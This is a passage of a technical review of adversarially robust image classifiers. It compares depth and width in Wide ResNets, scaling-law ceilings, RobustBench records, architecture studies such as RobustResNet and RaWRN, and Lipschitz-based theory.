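A shallow network about the same size as WRN-82-8 would be WRN-28-15, with 82 million weights. At the average rates for depth and width in the 2020 grid with external images, WRN-82-8 should be a little under half a point better, but that estimate extrapolates to a network far deeper and narrower than any in the grid. Chance or the different mix of real and generated images could also produce a difference of 0.4 points. The result shows that a smaller network can win with more data, but without a WRN-28-15 trained on 349 million images, it provides very little evidence about whether the smaller network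 had to be deep.

Bartoldson and colleagues don't explain why they chose 82 and 94 layers. They used Wide ResNets because these were already widely used for this problem. Their formulas determined only the number of weights, and depths of 82 and 94 with width multipliers of 8 and 16 are one of many ways to reach the recommended sizes.

### The ceiling near 90%

With an unlimited network, unlimited images and an FID of zero, only E = 0.48 remains of the predicted loss. The conversion to accuracy then gives

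1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90

so robust accuracy should level off near 90%. The second formula has E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 87%.

The accuracy ceiling is lower with existing generated images. At an FID of 1.65, the best in the study, the remaining loss is 0.56 and accuracy would level off at about 84%.

The formula also roughly breaks down the 16-point gap between WRN-94-16 and the 90% ceiling. About 4.4 points are due to the limited size of the network, 5.6 to the limited number of images and 6.3 to their imperfect quality. An infinitely large network trained on the same images would gain only the 4.4 points, and the next doubling of the weights, through either depth or width, would gain about 0.7.

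Coming close to the ceiling would take far more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the training compute of WRN-94-16, would give a loss of 0.61 with images of roughly today's quality, which corresponds to 80% accuracy. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class processors. According to the formula, the best use of that much compute would be to train a network with a few trillion weights on tens of trillions of 32-by-32-pixel images.

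These figures are long extrapolations. The largest run in the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the 10³⁰ estimate extends the curve by more than nine orders of magnitude. The ceiling also depends on image quality that no generator has reached. The fitted constants apply to one training recipe and one family of networks. A better recipe or architecture would have its own constants, so 10³⁰ operations is not a lower bound on the compute needed for robustness.

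### Images that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula, but Bartoldson and colleagues looked for another cause in the attacked images. AutoAttack made WRN-94-16 misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked versions of those images.

The three people averaged about 64% on these images. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 did worse, with 44% on the difficult images and 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

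The participants also classified the unattacked versions, to check whether the originals were too hard. Every participant did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions. So the attack itself made the images harder for people, although the permitted change is supposed to be too small to affect the true label.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, the network and most participants chose the same wrong class. For example, an attacked image labelled "horse" can look like a dog. The rest showed no clear object of any class.

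Without the invalid images, the robust accuracy of WRN-94-16 rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the combined accuracy of the network and an average person rises to 96.46%. Some of the network's apparent errors are therefore errors in the benchmark, but most are not, since 1,902 of the 2,629 misclassified images passed as valid.

The close agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is weaker support than it looks. All three participants worked on the project, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack targeted the network, so the study doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. The ceiling also varies by three percentage points between the two formulas. The study still makes a limit below 100% plausible, since a robust network cannot be expected to recognise a horse in a picture that an attack has changed to show a dog.

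### Lower returns than in ordinary training

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti et al. asked whether more compute is a practical way to improve robustness. They adversarially trained a collection of models and found that larger models were not proportionately more robust. Additional operations brought smaller improvements than they do in ordinary training.

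Both studies conclude that scale alone is not enough, but they are not fully independent, because Bhavya Kailkhura worked on both. Bartoldson and colleagues add that scaling helped less than it could have, partly because the networks were too large for the number of images. WRN-82-8 gained 0.90 points without more training compute. However, correcting the balance gives only a one-time gain, and the scaling law predicts slow progress even when compute is always allocated optimally.

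Debenedetti et al. also found some of the top-performing techniques hard to reproduce exactly, which suggests that minor changes in the training setup affect the results. This is another reason to be cautious about differences of a few tenths of a point between networks from different groups, such as the unexplained part of WRN-82-8's gain.

The attacker's compute is fixed in all these estimates, and AutoAttack has had the same settings throughout the CIFAR-10 records. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that many modern attacks succeed more often when given more compute, so experiments with a fixed attack support only limited conclusions. If attackers also scaled up, reaching a given robustness could take more compute than the scaling law implies.

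### The record in 2026

As of April 2026, WRN-94-16 was still first on RobustBench. The top three entries all use networks deeper than 70 layers.

| Rank | Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 93.68 |
| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 73.10 | 93.60 |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 71.59 | 93.11 |
| 4 | RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 93.27 |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | 93.25 |
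| 15 | WRN-106-16 | 64.58 | 88.50 |

The deepest network in the table is the least robust because its training data was much worse. RaWRN-70-16, a modified Wide ResNet, and the WRN-70-16 below it both trained on 50 million generated images.

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after training. WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operation lowers this to 73.10%, below that of the original network. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found.

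Robust networks also remain less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks and found gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points where the architectures matched directly.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and use attention to relate them, have since surpassed WRN-94-16 in published results. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report that their largest adversarially trained model, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. RobustBench did not list the model in April 2026, but the newest entries there date from 2024, so the absence is little reason to doubt the result.

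ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs, or 500 million images, the same number as WRN-94-16. It drew its generated images from a pool of only 50 million but still scored 1.26 points higher. Its recipe differed in several other ways, including the optimiser. Wu and colleagues tested that optimiser on WRN-28-10, where it added only 0.11 points, so it probably doesn't explain the lead.

A smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs. This is 0.62 points more than WRN-70-16 after the same number of epochs, with about a third of the weights and 56% of the computation per image. At this level of robustness, whether to use a Wide ResNet at all seems to matter more than how deep or wide to make it.

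Longer training helped the transformers more than greater size did. Replacing ViT-B/2 with ViT-L/2, which is roughly three times as large, added 0.86 points at 2,000 epochs. Training ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs instead added 1.21 points. Both options take about eight hours at the training speeds Wu and colleagues report for their hardware, so the smaller network was the better use of the time, as it had been for WRN-82-8. Training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added another 2.80 points.

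## Independent tests of network shape at equal cost

The Wide ResNets compared so far have the same number of blocks and the same width multiplier in all three stages. Other research groups varied the stages separately, which allows many more shapes at equal cost. "Equal cost" can then mean either equal computation or an equal number of weights. Each weight in an early stage takes more computation than one in a later stage, so two networks with uneven stages can need the same computation even though one has half as many weights.

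### Hundreds of depth and width settings

The largest of these tests comes from *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, by a group at Michigan State University and Sun Yat-sen University. The group adversarially trained networks with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. The depth settings used 2 to 11 blocks per stage, for a total of 16 to 70 layers. The width settings used one of eight multipliers, from 4 to 20, for each stage.

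The group trained all of these networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone for 100 epochs, using ten-step PGD, batches of 128 images and a learning rate that fell tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. It then measured robust accuracy under CW40, a 40-step Carlini-Wagner attack. CW40 is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack and gives accuracies one to two points higher.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports a rank correlation with robust accuracy of 0.561 for depth and 0.220 for width. Ignoring ties, the deeper of two randomly chosen networks was therefore more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider one about 61%. The paper considers neither correlation substantial and concludes that adding blocks or channels doesn't automatically make a network more robust.

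That warning is fair, but depth correlated with robustness much more strongly than width did, even though the width settings covered a much larger range of network sizes than the depth settings.

At any given amount of computation, robust accuracy also varied considerably with how a network divided its blocks or channels among the stages. The best networks had few blocks and few channels in the last stage, and the worst had many.

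### Shrinking the last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already found that a smaller last stage can improve robustness. They started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each stage, and trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks across its three stages. They used plain adversarial training and tested the networks with a 20-step PGD attack.

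Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than others with 20 million. Among networks of about 20 million weights, robust accuracy differed by up to six points. WRN-34-10 ranked 45th. The most robust network had half as many weights, with nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third.

When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the last stage by reducing its width multiplier from 10 to 4 also raised robustness, giving 54.99% robust accuracy with 17 million weights, compared with about 52% for WRN-34-10 with 46 million. Removing the last stage altogether lowered robust accuracy by two points, so the network needs some capacity there.

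Huang and colleagues then widened this narrower network without adding layers. Doubling all its width multipliers quadrupled the number of weights, from 17 million to 68 million, but raised robust accuracy only from 54.99% to 55.35%, about 0.2 points per doubling of the weights.

These results contradict the belief that a larger network is always more robust, but they are consistent with the claim that depth helps more than width. The best of the 125 networks is much smaller than WRN-34-10 but slightly deeper, with 17 blocks instead of 15.

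Adding one block to each stage of a uniform Wide ResNet puts 76% of the new weights in the last stage, where Huang and colleagues found extra capacity useless or harmful. The gain from depth in such networks may therefore come mostly from the blocks added to the first two stages, and distributing the same number of layers differently might increase it.

The largest of these networks, WRN-34-R, has multipliers of 20, 20 and 8. Huang and colleagues compared it with WRN-34-12, which has nearly as many weights (66 million, compared with 68 million for WRN-34-R). Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R scored higher by 0.85 points with plain adversarial training, 1.63 with TRADES and 0.60 with 500,000 external images. But WRN-34-R needs about twice as much computation (19.1 billion multiplications per image, compared with 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12) because so many of its weights are in the early stages.

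*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* compares WRN-34-R with WRN-46-14 at nearly equal computation. In averages of three runs with TRADES training, WRN-34-R reached 53.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, and WRN-46-14, with 18.6 billion multiplications, reached 52.63%. WRN-34-R, which has the small last stage, was still 0.60 points ahead, with about half the weights and 12 fewer layers.

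### The best share of depth

The Michigan State group next looked for the best balance between depth and width at a fixed amount of computation. It measured the balance by the share

r = (total blocks) / (total blocks + total width multipliers)

where both totals run over the three stages. A larger r means a deeper and narrower network. Based on its first experiments, the group divided the blocks among the stages in the ratio 2:2:1 and the multipliers in the ratio 2:2.5:1, then varied r between 0.3 and 0.95.

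Robust accuracy rose steadily until r was about 0.7 and fell quickly beyond that. At equal computation, deep and narrow networks were therefore more robust than shallow and wide ones, up to that value of r. Over the plotted range, the choice of r changed robust accuracy by at most about three points at 5 billion multiplications and about two at 20 billion. The group ran the test on CIFAR-10 with the 100-epoch recipe, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained for much longer on generated images.

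From this rule, the group derived four shapes, A1 to A4. The layer counts below assume ordinary Wide ResNet blocks.

| Shape | Multiplications (billions) | Blocks per stage | Width multipliers | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 14, 14, 7 | 5, 7, 3 | 74 |
| A2 | 10 | 17, 17, 8 | 7, 9, 4 | 88 |
| A3 | 20 | 22, 22, 11 | 8, 11, 5 | 114 |
| A4 | 40 | 27, 28, 13 | 10, 14, 6 | 140 |

With ordinary blocks, these shapes were about two points more robust than standard Wide ResNets with the same computation and had about half the weights. Part of this gain comes from the smaller last stage, so the gain overstates the advantage of depth over width. For small networks, the combined rule was about two points better than adjusting only the numbers of blocks and about one point better than adjusting only the widths.

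The rule divides additional computation between depth and width. From A1 to A4, computation grows eightfold. The number of blocks roughly doubles, which roughly doubles computation, and the width doubles, which quadruples it. The rule therefore starts from a much deeper network than WRN-28-10 but puts more of the growth into width than depth, whereas the step from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 puts slightly more into depth.

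### RobustResNet-A4 against WRN-70-16

The group's final networks, RobustResNets, combine these shapes with a new residual block. The block replaces two 3×3 convolutions with a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution split into several smaller ones, and another 1×1 convolution. It also includes a squeeze-and-excitation module, which rescales each channel based on the image's content.

The next table shows each RobustResNet's lead in AutoAttack accuracy over a standard network with similar computation. In the 100-epoch comparisons, the group trained both networks itself, three times each. In the CutMix comparisons, it trained only the RobustResNets and took the standard networks' results from Rebuffi and colleagues.

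| RobustResNet (weights in millions) | Standard network (weights in millions) | Lead, 100 epochs of TRADES (points) | Lead, CutMix recipe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (19) | WRN-28-10 (37) | +2.76 | +1.89 |
| A2 (39) | WRN-34-12 (67) | +3.52 | – |
| A3 (76) | WRN-46-14 (128) | +3.21 | – |
| A4 (147) | WRN-70-16 (267) | +3.49 | +1.03 |

The last lead in the CutMix column is the group's best-known result, 61.10% for RobustResNet-A4 against 60.07% for WRN-70-16. Both recipes use TRADES, CutMix, weight averaging and 400 epochs, but the networks come from different groups and probably different code. The 60.07% is also an AA+MT result, which should make little difference. If each network's standard deviation is 0.24 points, as in the ten runs of WRN-28-10 with CutMix, the 1.03-point lead is three times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. The lead is probably not just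 luck, but small differences in the recipes could account for some of it.

When the recipes match, the lead is much larger, 56.29% against 52.80%. Apparently a better architecture helps more when the recipe is weak. Increasing the number of weights sevenfold, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, added only 1.14 points with the 100-epoch recipe but more than 2.5 with the DeepMind group's recipes.

With external images, the advantage nearly disappears for the largest networks. RobustResNet-A1 reached 63.70%, compared with 62.80% for WRN-28-10 in the 2020 study. RobustBench lists an A4 network from the Michigan State group at 65.79%, close to the 65.88% of the 2020 WRN-70-16, which has nearly twice as many weights. The recipes don't match here either, and the DeepMind group's own results for WRN-70-16 ranged from 65.06% to 66.56%, depending on image selection and augmentation.

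None of these leads isolates the effect of shape, because RobustResNets also use a different block. The group also trained a network with the new block and the shape of WRN-70-16, so its results allow the effects of block and shape to be roughly separated. All three networks in the table need about 39 billion multiplications and were trained with the 100-epoch recipe.

| Shape and block | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | Robust, 20-step PGD (%) | Robust, CW40 (%) |
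|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, ordinary block | 267 | 85.51 | 56.78 | 54.52 |
| WRN-70-16 shape, new block | 270 | 86.55 | 60.48 | 57.78 |
| A4 shape, new block | 147 | 87.10 | 60.26 | 57.90 |

The new block added 3.26 points under CW40, and the new shape added another 0.12. Under 20-step PGD, the new shape lost 0.22 points. At this size, the A4 shape uses 45% fewer weights with about the same robustness, but it explains almost none of A4's lead over WRN-70-16.

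The order of the changes matters, since the same kind of reshaping gained about two points in networks with ordinary blocks. One possible reason for the overlap is that the new block also adds depth, because it passes the signal through at least three convolutions in sequence instead of two. Replacing the ordinary block with this three-convolution design, without the splitting or the extra module, raised robust accuracy under CW40 by 0.55 points at nearly the same size and computation. A network with 33 such blocks already has about 100 layers, so it may have less to gain from further depth.

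### The ratio of width to depth

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that would also apply to networks with more than three stages. For a network with n stages, they calculate

width–depth ratio = average of Wᵢ / Dᵢ over the first n − 1 stages

where Wᵢ is the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage i and Dᵢ is its number of blocks. They leave out the last stage because earlier work had found that reducing its capacity improves robustness.

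To find the best range of width-to-depth ratios, Peng and colleagues trained randomly chosen networks with three to six stages on ImageNet, each with about 26 million weights. They used Fast-AT, a low-compute form of adversarial training, and measured robustness with a ten-step PGD attack at three perturbation limits. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio rose, so deep and narrow networks did better here too. But when the ratio was close to zero, training became unstable and robustness fell. The ratios of the most robust 10% of networks at each limit overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5.

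ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, has a ratio of 32. Reshaping it to fit the range raised its robust accuracy from 30.59% to 33.87% at a limit of 4/255, with almost no change in the number of weights. Peng and colleagues trained each version three times, and the standard deviations were at most 0.15 points, so the gain is not due to chance. But the reshaped network's last stage also has one block instead of three and about half the channels, so some of the gain may come from making that stage smaller, as in the Michigan State study.

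For a uniform Wide ResNet with n blocks per stage and width multiplier k, the ratio simplifies to 24k/n. WRN-70-16 has a ratio of 24 × 16 / 11, or about 35, well above the recommended range. The next table applies both rules to networks from earlier comparisons. Neither study published these figures for all of them.

| Network | Share of depth, r | Width–depth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 | 0.17 | 120 |
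| WRN-28-10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-46-15 | 0.32 | 51 |
| WRN-70-16 | 0.41 | 35 |
| WRN-94-16 | 0.48 | 26 |
| WRN-82-8 | 0.62 | 15 |
| WRN-106-8 | 0.68 | 11 |
| A4 shape, ordinary blocks | 0.69 | 11 |
| Recommended | about 0.7 | 7.5 to 13.5 |

The two rules agree closely, although one comes from CIFAR-10 and the other from ImageNet. They are not completely independent, since Peng and colleagues drew on the earlier architecture studies, but they derived their range from their own experiments. Under both rules, WRN-46-15 is closer to the optimum than WRN-28-20, which agrees with the matched pair of 2020, and WRN-70-16 is too wide for its depth. A uniform network of roughly the same size as WRN-70-16 would need about 130 layers and a multiplier of 11 or 12 to fall within the recommended range of ratios.

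Of the recent record networks, WRN-82-8 comes closest to both recommendations, so its shape may explain why it did slightly better than the scaling law predicted. However, Peng and colleagues tested the ratio only on networks a third of its size.

### RaWRN-70-16

Peng and colleagues also modified Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and marked the new versions with "Ra", for robust architecture. These versions have new depths and widths, a different input stage, squeeze-and-excitation modules and SiLU activations. The robust accuracies below were measured under AutoAttack.

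| Training | Network | Standard (%) | Ra version (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, plain loss | WRN-28-10 | 48.45 | 51.96 | +3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 only, plain loss | WRN-34-12 | 49.35 | 51.78 | +2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 only, plain loss | WRN-70-16 | 50.19 | 52.13 | +1.94 |
| 1 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 61.66 | 65.11 | +3.45 |
| 1 million generated images | WRN-34-12 | 62.83 | 65.71 | +2.88 |
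| 1 million generated images | WRN-70-16 | 65.02 | 66.33 | +1.31 |
| 50 million generated images | WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | 71.07 | +0.38 |

The gain shrinks as the networks grow. The width–depth rule would predict this, since WRN-70-16 is closer to the recommended range than the smaller networks and so has less to gain from a new shape. But the other changes might also help large networks less, and these results can't separate the two explanations. The gain also depends on the loss. With TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, the Ra version of WRN-28-10 gained only 0.31 points.

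Some of the gains with generated images are also overstated because the standard networks underperformed. Wang and colleagues, whose training method Peng and colleagues adopted, had reached 63.35% with WRN-28-10 and 65.54% with WRN-70-16 when training with a million generated images. The Ra versions beat those results by 1.76 and 0.79 points.

The best-known comparison is 71.07% against 70.69%, Wang and colleagues' published result for the standard network. If each result has a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the gain of 0.38 is 2.2 times the standard deviation of the difference. The gain may therefore be real, but it reflects all four changes, and no published result shows how much comes from the new depths and widths.

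### A different route to robustness

All of these studies used adversarial training and measured robustness by attacking the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead built networks whose robustness can be proved. Each layer limits how much the distance between two inputs can grow, so a small change to the image cannot cause a large change in the output. If the highest class score exceeds the others by a wide enough margin, no perturbation up to a certain size can change the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with this guarantee.

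Hu and colleagues tested five network shapes, each with about a billion weights, on 400 classes of ImageNet. The robustness guarantee covers all perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 1.

| Layers | Width | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

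Adding depth helped up to 32 layers and then began to hurt. Shape mattered little overall, with only 1.4 points between the best and worst networks despite a sixteenfold difference in depth.

Two further series of networks each varied only depth or only width. At 32 layers, widening the network enough to double its weights added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy each time. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 16 layers added 2.3 points, from 16 to 32 added 1.5, and from 32 to 64 added 0.7. Adding layers was therefore a better use of extra weights than adding width in shallow networks, but a worse one beyond about 16 to 32 layers.

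The results for the deepest network are inconsistent. With 128 layers and a width of 2,048, it has 28.9% certified accuracy in the equal-size comparison but 26.8% in the series that changes the depth. Either the two runs differed in something other than shape and number of weights, or one of the figures is wrong. If 26.8% is correct, too much depth hurts considerably more than the equal-size comparison suggests. If 28.9% is correct, going from 64 to 128 layers still helped at that width.

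Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern without adversarial training, which makes it more plausible that robust networks in general have a best balance between depth and width. Their results don't show where that balance lies for a Wide ResNet, however. LipNeXt has no convolutions, and its layers preserve distances by design, which removes one way that extra depth could make an ordinary network less robust. The perturbation limit, dataset and network sizes also differ, so LipNeXt's optimum of 32 layers is no reason to think that 70 are too many for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

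## What theory says about depth and width

A theory of robustness could explain the advantage of depth by showing that deeper networks react less to small changes in their input. Most of the relevant theorems measure this reaction with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit change of its input. It is the smallest L for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The local Lipschitz constant considers only inputs within the attacker's limit ε around one image. If the loss has local constant L, an attack can raise it by at most εL.

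None of the main theorems predicts that depth beats width at equal size. But the experiments behind one of them suggest that the 2020 grid may have exaggerated the advantage of depth.

### Correct predictions and stable predictions

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one that perturbs a network's weights during training) splits robust accuracy into two conditions. A network is robust on an image if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and no permitted perturbation changes its prediction. Perturbation stability is the share of images that meet the second condition, even if the prediction is wrong.

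They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets three times each on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack. The table shows their results for TRADES at its usual strength. The last column, which they did not publish, is stability minus robust accuracy.

| Width multiplier | Clean (%) | Stable (%) | Robust (%) | Stable but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 21.52 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 13.82 |
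| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 13.07 |

Wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and Wu and colleagues concluded that they are more vulnerable to perturbations. The last column weakens that conclusion. From width 1 to width 10, stability fell by 2.08 points, but the share of predictions that were stable and wrong fell by 8.45 points. The width-10 network was less stable overall because it made fewer stable mistakes. About 64% of its correct predictions stayed correct under attack, compared with 63% for the width-1 network.

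Their results for plain adversarial training support the conclusion better. The share of correct predictions that survived fell from 62.1% at width 1 to 59.3% at width 5 and 58.5% at width 10.

### Width and the local Lipschitz constant

To explain the lower stability, Wu and colleagues proved that in a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units each, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH). The local Lipschitz constant therefore has the same bound. They also estimated this constant for Wide ResNets from the largest gradient during each ten-step training attack, and found that it was generally larger in wider networks.

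The measurements are more convincing than the theorem, because an upper bound that grows with width doesn't prove that the constant itself grows. The proof also requires the weights to stay very close to their initial values and the perturbation to be smaller than a fixed multiple of 1/(H⁶(log m)³), where H⁶ is about 1.5 billion for 34 layers.

At equal size, the bound favours wide networks over deep ones, the opposite of what the experiments found. Such a network has roughly m²H weights, so doubling the number of weights through width raises the bound by 19%, while doubling it through depth raises the bound by 41%.

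### Stronger regularisation for wider networks

The practical advice from this work doesn't depend on the theorem. Wu and colleagues write the training loss as

clean loss + λ × (largest increase in loss that an attack can cause)

With λ = 1, this is plain adversarial training. In TRADES, λ is the weight called β above. They tried several values of λ at each width and found that wider networks need a larger one. The robust accuracies below are measured under the PGD attack.

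| Loss | Width 1 (%) | Width 5 (%) | Width 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| TRADES, best λ | 48.01 (λ = 9) | 55.61 (λ = 12) | 56.43 (λ = 18) |
| Plain loss, λ = 1 | 47.99 | 50.87 | 50.12 |
| Plain loss, best λ | 49.24 (λ = 1.25) | 54.36 (λ = 1.75) | 55.78 (λ = 2) |

At the usual settings, width 10 was no better than width 5. When each width used its best λ, width 10 was ahead by 0.82 points with TRADES and 1.42 points with the generalised plain loss.

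The width-10 network's lead of 1.42 points depends on a single setting, λ = 2. The width-5 network was ahead at every smaller λ tested. Raising λ from 1.75 to 2 increased the width-10 network's robust accuracy by 2.13 points but hardly changed its clean accuracy or stability. Since 2 was the largest value tested, it's unclear whether this increase was the start of a trend or an outlier.

The size of the effect also depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested TRADES networks with three other attacks: Carlini-Wagner, FAB and Square. FAB and Square are also part of AutoAttack.

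| Attack | Width 5, λ = 6 (%) | Width 10, λ = 6 (%) | Width 5, best λ (%) | Width 10, best λ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.50 | 54.23 | 55.56 | 56.29 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 53.14 | 54.02 | 53.28 | 54.57 |
| FAB | 52.13 | 52.68 | 52.55 | 54.06 |
| Square | 56.79 | 57.64 | 56.88 | 58.04 |

At λ = 6, the usual setting, the width-5 network did better than wider networks only under PGD. Under the other attacks, wider networks already did better at that setting, and their advantage grew somewhat with a larger λ.

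Searching for λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization. It tunes λ on a very thin network and records the ratio between the two parts of the loss at the end of training. It then adjusts λ throughout the wide network's training to keep that ratio about the same. For WRN-34-10, this gave λ = 16.43 and 56.46% robust accuracy under PGD. That was as good as the manual search and took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192. Under AutoAttack, the network reached 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same shape, though the learning-rate schedules also differed.

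### A possible handicap in the 2020 grid

Gowal and colleagues trained all twelve networks in their grid with plain adversarial training, so λ was 1 for every shape. If wider networks need stronger regularisation, this choice held the widest ones back and made depth look better by comparison.

The matched pair fits this suspicion. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 had almost the same clean accuracy, so the gap in their robust accuracy comes from how many correct predictions survived the attack. On CIFAR-10 alone, 60.8% of the deeper network's correct predictions survived, compared with 59.6% of the wider network's. Regularising WRN-28-20 too little would produce such a difference, but so would a real benefit of depth.

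The TRADES results allow a rough estimate of the handicap. Using the best λ for each network improved the width-10 network's result relative to the width-5 network's by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the attack. In the matched pair, WRN-28-20 is only 1.33 times as wide as WRN-46-15. If the handicap grows by the same amount with every doubling of width, it accounts for 0.1 to 0.4 points of the 0.96-point gap between them. The same calculation with the plain loss gives 0.9 points, nearly the whole gap, but it relies on the odd result at λ = 2.

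Other results suggest that width has a small handicap. With external images and adjusted regularisation, Wu and colleagues reached 60.02% under AutoAttack with WRN-28-10 and 61.84% with WRN-28-20. This is a gain of 0.9 points per parameter doubling, compared with about 0.75 for the same two shapes in the grid and an average of 1.2 for depth. A larger λ also helped less when the training recipe was better. When they combined TRADES with weight perturbation, raising λ from 6 to 12 added only 0.33 points to WRN-34-10 under PGD, and a λ of 18 was worse than 6.

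The experiments varied only the width, and deeper networks may also need a larger λ. If they do, the fixed recipe held back both networks in the matched pair, and correcting it could widen or narrow the gap between them. Training both shapes with a range of λ values would settle this.

### Depth in networks close to their initial weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of depth directly in *Robustness in deep learning*, using fully connected ReLU networks trained on unattacked data. They also use the term perturbation stability, but define it as the average change in output when a small random perturbation is added to an input, so a larger value means a less robust network.

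Their main theorem assumes lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. For L layers of m units and o outputs, it gives

average change / ε ≲ [ √(L³m²β₁²β_L²) × e^(−m/L³) + √(m·o·β₁²β_L²) ] × γ^(L−2)

where β₁ and β_L are the standard deviations of the initial weights in the first and last layers. The factor γ is the standard deviation in the middle layers divided by √(2/m).

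The effect of depth depends mainly on γ. ReLU removes about half of a signal's energy in each layer, and the widely used He initialisation makes the weights just large enough to compensate. This gives γ = 1, so the bound grows with depth, at most in proportion to L^1.5. LeCun initialisation uses smaller weights, with γ = 1/√2, so each extra layer lowers the bound by about 29%. If γ were above 1, the bound would grow exponentially with depth.

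Depth improves robustness only when the signal fades as it passes through the network. Such a network is less sensitive to perturbations partly because it is less sensitive to any change in its input, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks are hard to train from this initialization.

Ignoring constants, the bound for a network with L layers rises with width m until m reaches L³/2, then falls towards a constant. This turning point is 500 units for 10 layers and about 11,000 for 28 layers, whereas the widest layers of WRN-28-20 have only 1,280 channels. Zhu and colleagues describe width as good for robustness because they focus on networks wider than the turning point.

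In their experiments with up to 10 layers, depth made networks more sensitive with He initialisation and less sensitive with LeCun initialisation, which agreed with the theorem. They also found ResNet-34 more sensitive than ResNet-18. With adversarial training, however, Rebuffi and colleagues' ResNet-34 was at least two points more robust than their ResNet-18.

The theorem might not carry over to adversarially trained Wide ResNets, for several good reasons. Adversarial training changes the weights specifically to make the network less sensitive, so sensitivity at initialisation may be a poor predictor of sensitivity after training. Residual shortcuts let signals bypass the blocks. Normalisation layers rescale the signal, which cancels much of the effect of the initial weight scale that γ measures. The theorem also averages over random perturbations, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

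Zhu and colleagues have a separate theorem for weights that move far from their initial values. It covers only two-layer networks early in training, where width helps, so it can't show the effect of depth.

### The law of robustness

A model with about n parameters can usually fit n training points. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a smooth fit to noisy data needs about nd parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions. If a model with p parameters of moderate size fits the data more closely than the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of √(nd/p). The proof uses the fact that a smooth function is unlikely to fit random labels by chance. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability is about e^(−nd/L²), and p parameters provide only about e^p meaningfully different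 functions. A good fit therefore needs p to be at least about nd/L².

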